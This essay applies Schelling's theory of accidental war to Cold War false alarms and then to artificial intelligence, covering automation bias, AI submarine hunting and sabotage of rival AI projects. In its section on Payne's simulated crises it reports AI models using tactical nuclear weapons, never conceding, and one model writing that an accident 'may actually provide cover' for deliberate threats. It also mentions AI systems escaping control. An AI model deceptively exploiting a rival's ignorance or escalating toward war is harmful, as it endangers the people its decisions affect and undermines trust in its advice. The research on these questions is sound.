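Schelling had not expected the hotline to make enemies trust each other. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he retold Xenophon's story of a Greek army leaving Persia while a Persian army watched it. The Greek commander knew that frightened people had sometimes struck first at others who meant them no harm, so he asked the Persians for a meeting to end the suspicion. The Persians used the meeting to kill the Greek leaders. Schelling thought the Greeks' mistake was to believe that the only way to make distrust safe was to replace it with trust.

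This partly answers the common objection that hotlines work only if each side trusts the other to want a way out of the crisis. Miller quotes it from a 2014 report by Chatham House, a British research institute. But a government can believe a message without trusting the sender in general. If Moscow tells Washington that one missile took off by accident, American officers can see whether others follow. A promise that bombers are standing down means little if satellites show crews loading them. Baliga and Sjöström's finding that talk can sometimes stop a spiral does not require trust either, since even the aggressive governments in their model have a reason to take part.

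Schelling cared most about communication after a war had started. He wrote that probably no measure was "more critical to the process of arms control" than making sure enemies at war could still talk to each other. The hotline was badly suited to this. The Australian strategist Desmond Ball concluded in 1991 that it could not keep Moscow and Washington connected throughout a nuclear exchange. Schelling was disappointed by how little followed from the hotline. In 1984 he wrote that he and others had seen it as a first step towards many more arrangements for calming a crisis. Three years later the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchange notices around the clock.

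### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Neither government is known to have used the hotline during the three best-known false alarms of the following years, although all three resembled the accidents Schelling had described.

On 9 November 1979 a computer at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado put data from a simulated attack onto live warning screens. Officers there, at the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command saw what looked like a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. The officers directly checked the satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles and found no sign of an attack. They ruled one out in about six minutes.

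On 3 June 1980 screens at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The screens in Colorado showed no attack, and again the sensors had detected nothing. The same thing happened three days later, while engineers were trying to reproduce the fault. They traced it to a 46-cent computer chip. The computer constantly sent messages to prove that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real warning, with a zero where the number of missiles would go, and the broken chip had been turning some of the zeros into twos.

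In both years, a real attack would have left the president only a few minutes to decide, because a missile from a submarine off the American coast could hit Washington in about ten minutes.

The Soviet alarm, on 26 September 1983, came at a worse time. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner that month, and Soviet intelligence officers had orders to look for signs of an American surprise attack. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel on duty at a command centre near Moscow, saw a satellite report of one American missile launch and then four more. The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he told them it was false. He later said that he had been only about half sure, but that he did not expect the United States to start a war with five missiles and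 that he distrusted the new satellite system. Ground radar had not confirmed the launch, but it could not have done so until the missiles rose above the horizon, many minutes later.

The American cases fit part of Schelling's argument. Bomber crews could start their engines without committing anyone to war, which was the purpose of the fail-safe procedure. The United States also had about half of its strategic warheads on submarines, so it would have kept a large retaliatory force even if the president had waited during a real attack. But the officers waited because their instruments disagreed, not because of these safeguards, and they dismissed the alarms before any president had to weigh the danger of delay.

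Secure forces did not remove all the pressure to act quickly. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, found that American war planners always gave high priority to hitting missile sites, air bases and command centres as soon as possible after a warning. A country with safe submarines can wait and still retaliate, but its planners may still want to destroy enemy weapons before the enemy can launch them.

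The Soviet case is harder to reconcile with the idea that secure forces gave people time. Most Soviet warheads were on land-based missiles, so Soviet leaders had more to lose by waiting. One officer, Petrov, reported the alarm as false, although he thought the odds were about even. He believed that some of his colleagues would have reported an attack. But he did not control any missiles, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation.

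None of these alarms came during a direct confrontation like the one over Cuba, and that probably mattered more than anything about the equipment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm on a given day. The chance that an alarm is real then depends on how likely an attack was to begin with:

| Chance of an attack that day, before any alarm | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance if a second sensor then sees nothing |
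|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 33% |

On an ordinary day, an officer who sees a warning can assume that the machine is broken. In a severe crisis, the same warning raises the chance of an attack to just over 90 per cent, the threshold above which Schelling's rule favours striking if a needless war would be nine times as bad as failing to strike in time. Suppose a second sensor misses one real attack in twenty and raises a false alarm one time in 1,000. If it detects nothing, the chance falls well below that threshold, but this helps only if the government can safely wait for the reading. Secure forces would therefore have mattered most in a crisis, and the alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not test them in one.

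### How rare are preemptive wars?

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the wars between states since 1816 and found only three that began mainly because the attacker expected the other side to attack soon: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. There should be many such wars if fear of attack drives governments to strike first.

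An essay published by the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, attributes the small number to uncertainty. Governments can rarely tell whether a rival is preparing to attack or to defend itself, so they seldom feel sure enough to strike. That agrees with Schelling's rule, since a needless war usually does so much harm. Politics can also outweigh the military advantage of striking first. In October 1973, hours before Egypt and Syria attacked, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, decided not to strike first because she feared losing American support.

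Two of Reiter's three cases resemble the situation that worried Schelling. In 1967 the Israeli air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground in a single morning, much as Wohlstetter feared Soviet missiles might destroy American bombers. In *Arms and Influence* Schelling blamed part of the disaster of 1914 on railways and army reserves, which made mobilization difficult and dangerous to stop once it had begun, whereas the American bomber crews of 1980 could turn their engines off.

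Reiter's count undermines the idea that mutual fear is a common cause of war. It is less useful for judging how dangerous that fear is when striking first brings a large advantage, because he measured the share of wars that began with preemption, while Schelling's theory concerns the share of crises that end in preemption under that condition. Few crises in any period have involved forces that a rival could destroy in half an hour. Nuclear weapons can also both encourage and discourage preemption, since they can make it far worse to be struck first and far worse to start a war by mistake.

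The absence of a nuclear war is also weak evidence, because there were only four serious alarms, counting the two in June 1980 separately. If each had carried a 10 per cent chance of war, the chance of all four passing without one would still have been about two in three. At 50 per cent each, it would have been one in sixteen. The record makes very high risks unlikely, but it is too short to distinguish a risk of 10 per cent from one close to zero.

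### Schelling's crisis games

Schelling had some evidence of his own that people are hard to frighten into war. In the early 1960s he took part in crisis games for American officials and officers, and sometimes for people from other NATO governments. A "red" team played the Soviet side and a "blue" team the American side, usually in a crisis over Berlin, while a control team ran the game. In a 1986 interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH, he said he had expected it to be easy to push the players to the brink of nuclear war. The organisers of his first game set it at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command because they assumed the fighting would turn nuclear very quickly, but over many games almost nothing happened there.

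The control team tried to cause trouble by giving each side false information about what the other was doing. "It rarely worked," Schelling said. He thought senior American officials were too cautious to do anything in a game that they would consider reckless in real life, and that they expected the Soviets to be just as cautious. Chapter 9 predicts the same result when both sides think an attack is unlikely.

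One game tested a NATO plan that divided a crisis into three stages and fixed in advance what the allies would do in each. After two and a half days, the players agreed that the plan's main effect was to make them argue about which stage they were in instead of what to do next. A rule for responding to a missile warning could have the same weakness, since somebody still has to decide whether the warning is real.

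Schelling said he hoped the games meant that real escalation is hard to start. The games are better evidence about American officials than about Soviet ones, because other Americans or their allies played the Soviet side. The players also had days to manoeuvre around Berlin, while Petrov had minutes to judge a report of missiles in flight.

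## Do these ideas apply to artificial intelligence?

People who write about AI and war often cite Schelling, but seldom for his account of accidental war. Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who worked on new weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, comes closest. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he cites Schelling on crisis stability, which Horowitz calls strategic stability. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, cites *Arms and Influence* on preventive war. Others make similar arguments to Schelling's without citing him. Schelling's theory fits AI in warning systems, and AI that hunts for submarines, much better than it fits a race to build superintelligence.

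### Better warning and the people who check it

AI could give leaders more time to decide or less. A program that recognises a missile launch sooner would leave them more minutes, and Horowitz points out that tired or undertrained people make mistakes too. But nobody has data from real nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train the program on simulated ones. An enemy could also hack it or feed it false signals. And a military that trusts the program may cut the number of officers watching the screens, leaving nobody to doubt an alarm as Petrov did.

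The officers who remain may also become less sceptical, a problem known as automation bias. Horowitz describes experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitoring instruments without an automated aid did better than people with one that was very reliable but imperfect. Those with the aid missed events it had not flagged and followed its advice when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

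A better algorithm could detect more attacks and raise fewer false alarms, which in Schelling's model would make both countries safer. But automation bias can cancel this gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers using their own judgement catch 90 of every 100 false alarms. If they come to defer to the machine half the time, they catch only 45, and 55 reach the country's leaders instead of 10. The new system would have to cut false alarms by more than 80 per cent to keep the number reaching the leaders from rising.

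Horowitz expects trust in such systems to change over time. Militaries may trust them too much at first, then too little after some accidents, and only later about the right amount. He thinks trusting them slightly too little could be useful in missile warning, as a guard against automation bias.

He also argues that governments confident in their retaliatory forces have little reason to take risks with AI, while a vulnerable nuclear power such as North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted. This is Schelling's choice between relying on warning and building forces that can survive an attack. The governments with the most to lose by waiting are the most likely to automate, so a false alarm is most dangerous when it reaches one of them.

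The Soviet Union's Perimeter system shows that automation can both reduce and increase the risk of accidental war. By most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Leaders who trusted such a system would not need to launch on a doubtful warning to ensure retaliation. But a fault in its sensors and communications could have been disastrous.

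In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), P. W. Singer, who writes about war and technology, doubts that any government will let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. He argues that political leaders do not give away the most important decision of their lives, and cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military that found none about nuclear decisions. He worries more that AI will make people more likely to choose war by intensifying arms races, adding to misperception and shortening the time to decide. Singer does not cite Schelling, but this concern is close to Schelling's claim that decisions, not accidents, cause war.

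Singer's best argument concerns beliefs about who gains by striking first. Before 1914, many leaders thought that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, but in the trenches they favoured the defender. Singer finds a similar belief about AI today. In Schelling's model, leaders act on the advantage they think a first strike would give them, so a mistaken belief can be as dangerous as a correct one. Such mistakes are easier to make about AI, because nobody can count a rival's AI capabilities the way they could count its battleships.

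Singer is less convincing about speed. He argues that hypersonic gliders, which use AI to manoeuvre around defences, can leave a government less than ten minutes to decide how to respond, instead of roughly 15 to 30. But he acknowledges that they fly little faster than intercontinental missiles. They reduce the time because sensors along the route detect them later, although satellites can still detect the heat of the rocket that launches them. The lost minutes matter most to a government that relies on missiles in silos or fears for its command centres.

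A warning system could also mislead while working as designed. Schelling's players agreed on what counted as attacking and what counted as waiting, but real adversaries may not. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) argues that Russia and Western countries mean different things by deterrence, and that Russian thinking gives more room to ambiguity, coercive signals and early escalation. A system built on Western assumptions might therefore classify a Russian warning as the start of an attack.

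### What AI models did in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had AI models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced an intended action, which did not have to match its actual choice.

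Payne reports that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games, or 20 out of 21. The exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or threats, in 20 games as well. Many news reports said that the models had gone nuclear 95 per cent of the time, but both figures are shares of games, not of the models' decisions, and neither counts all-out nuclear war.

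| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it went at least as far as threatening a strategic strike | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models reached all-out war three times, always in games between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Gemini chose it once, in a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because Payne's program sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one. The program revealed the change only to that player.

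At least one such accident occurred in 86 per cent of games. Schelling wanted a government in this position to reassure its rival at once, but the models sometimes tried to exploit the rival's ignorance. Claude, for example, wrote that its own accident "may actually provide cover" for deliberate nuclear threats. GPT-5.2's two wars are a poor test of Schelling's main idea because the accident turned a limited strike or a final warning directly into all-out war, with no decision in between.

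The games show some sign of reciprocal fear. In the first-strike scenario, Claude wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it chose to de-escalate. Deadlines had a larger effect. On an escalation scale where all-out war is 1,000, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. But the deadline usually threatened defeat, not a surprise attack, so this looks more like desperation than preemption. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

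None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. The officials who played Schelling's own crisis games were more cautious, but the comparison is weak because the rules were so different. A fair test would have people play Payne's game. Twenty-one games are also too few to estimate how often a real crisis would escalate, and AI companies have since released stronger models.

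Payne's players also had no allies, staff officers or faulty radar to deal with. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. The games are most useful as a warning to anyone testing an AI adviser, since a model that seems restrained may behave very differently under a deadline.

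### Finding the weapons meant to survive

AI could also raise the first-strike advantage by helping one country find and destroy another's retaliatory forces. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that such an attack has been out of reach mainly because of its cost. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford several huge projects at once:

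- radar satellites to spot the wakes of moving submarines, and laser satellites to see submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather
- underwater drones to follow the submarines once found
- tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived

In a longer assessment, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead would need two to five years to reach this position.

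At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, research and development take 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require the remaining costs, which include materials, welding and launches, to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale expects large savings there too, because much of the price of components comes from design and testing.

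His example of cheap missile defence assumes even more. In it, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while the missile it has to stop still costs $1 million. A tenfold fall would only make the two cost the same.

Horowitz gives the strongest reply, distinguishing between finding a weapon and destroying it. An attacker would have to track every mobile launcher across a large country at once and send the locations to its own weapons, and the launchers might move before those weapons arrived. Submarines would also be hard to track, because small drones have limited power and cannot easily communicate under water. Watching even the narrow passages that some submarines must use would take a very large number of sensors and advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI.

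The attacker also has to destroy almost all of the forces that could retaliate. If it has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines at sea, its chance of destroying all ten is only 35 per cent. At 99 per cent each, there is still about a one in ten chance that at least one survives to retaliate. A breakthrough that exposed every submarine at once would change these odds, because the attacker's successes would no longer be independent.

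Pruet and colleagues show why navies can't dismiss that possibility. They imagine AI making research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol, the field would have made as much progress as in a century at the old pace. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, and say nobody can yet measure how much AI will speed up such research.

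Horowitz's reply is strong against the idea that a country could soon disarm a major nuclear rival with confidence, but weaker against Pimpale's other claim, that fear of such an attack would change how governments behave long before anyone could carry it out. A government that thinks its submarines are becoming easier to find has more to lose by waiting, even if most of them would survive. Pimpale expects it to build more weapons, shorten its decision times and rely more on launching at the first warning. Each false alarm would then be more dangerous, as Schelling feared.

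Trinkunas and Lin expect similar reactions, and they also describe a danger that barely existed in 1960. A country might attack nuclear forces with conventional missiles or cyberweapons, hoping that its victim would hesitate to respond with nuclear weapons. If more countries shared that hope, striking first would look less reckless.

### Would a government attack a rival's AI project?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone. They used the term for AI far more capable than people, which could give its owner military dominance or escape human control. They expected a threatened government to sabotage the project first, perhaps with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. They called this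 standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and thought it was already the default and that governments should make it more stable.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the argument into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. For the argument to hold, China must first expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States reaches superintelligence alone, which Delaney considers about 70 per cent likely. Given that fear, China must then delay the American project by at least six months, which he puts at about 60 per cent. Finally, the United States must back down rather than risk a world war, also at about 60 per cent. The probability of all three is about 25 per cent. His figures also imply a 17 per cent chance that China sabotages the project and the United States does not back down.

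Most of this is preventive war, not the preemption that Schelling modelled, because training an AI system is not an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, treats it as preventive war too. The difference is easy to see in a simple calculation. Let q be the chance that the rival's lead would prove decisive, L the loss if it did, s the chance that sabotage would prevent this, and C the expected cost of sabotage, including any war that follows. Sabotage pays when

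s × q × L > C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that q is 0.4 and s is 0.5. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if C is less than a fifth of L. If a nuclear war would be as bad as being dominated, even a 20 per cent chance of causing one is too high. The calculation is the same whether or not the rival is afraid.

Reciprocal fear could still arise later. If the United States expected sabotage, it might attack Chinese cyber units first or hide its project, and China might then hurry to act. Mazarr and two colleagues warned that such a standoff could become a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", because neither side would know when the other had gone too far. AI progress has no obvious equivalent to a distinct event like a missile launch. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter, and that China could begin with small acts of sabotage to show where its limits lie.

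The incentive to attack depends largely on whether being first in AI is decisive. Pruet and colleagues write that the country behind gains little by attacking if AI improves gradually as countries spend more on it, but that attacking looks much more attractive if a small lead suddenly becomes overwhelming. Mazarr expects progress to come in many small steps and to be faster in some fields than others, so that no single moment would let one side dominate. Delaney takes seriously the possibility that AI systems doing AI research could turn a small lead into a huge one.

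In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy argued that a country with nuclear weapons could still resist a rival with far more advanced AI, provided that its deterrent survived. If he is right, whether superintelligence is decisive depends largely on whether it can find the other side's nuclear-armed submarines.

The other weak point in the analogy is survivability. Developers might protect an AI project by putting data centres underground or spreading the work over many sites. A protected retaliatory force calms a rival, but a protected AI project would not, because it would keep getting stronger, which is what the rival fears. Plans to protect it could therefore tempt the rival to attack before the protections were in place.

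This leads supporters of MAIM to some odd recommendations. For someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, Delaney lists steps such as building data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and not giving them the strongest cybersecurity. The data centres would then be hostages, much as cities were in the Cold War, though governments would threaten them to stop research rather than to deter an attack. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, which worked because neither side could gain by striking first.

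Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to watch foreign projects closely, avoid falling far behind, and protect its data centres and the rest of society against attacks that use AI. He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His plan is closer to Schelling's thinking than MAIM is, but it works only while the two countries stay roughly level, because a well-protected American project with a long lead would frighten China despite any promises.

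### Crisis talks between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Singer thinks they agreed easily because neither man would have considered anything else. The agreement did not settle how either country should use AI in warning systems or conventional weapons, and those uses create much of the danger.

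Horowitz proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the Cold War agreement that helped American and Soviet warships avoid misunderstandings at sea. Participating governments would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and send each other notices that might stop an accident from escalating. He suggests building on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea. He expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime and thinks the Cold War agreement reduced the risk only mildly.

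An AI accident would be harder to explain over a hotline than a stray missile. If a drone attacks a ship, nobody watching can tell whether it was ordered to attack or malfunctioned, or how autonomously it was acting. The drone's owner could share its records or software as proof, but the other side might learn from them how to defeat it. Schelling's crisis observers posed the same problem, because information that reassured the other side could also expose weaknesses.

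Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that governments developed and tightly controlled nuclear technology, while private companies lead AI research. If Chinese officials called about a worrying AI project, American officials might have to ask the company before they could answer.

The 1971 agreement on unexplained nuclear incidents is a possible model for AI. A similar agreement could require each government to tell the other immediately if one of its AI systems had escaped control or attacked without orders. The message would be easier to believe if the attacks then stopped, so the sender would need a reliable way to shut the system down.
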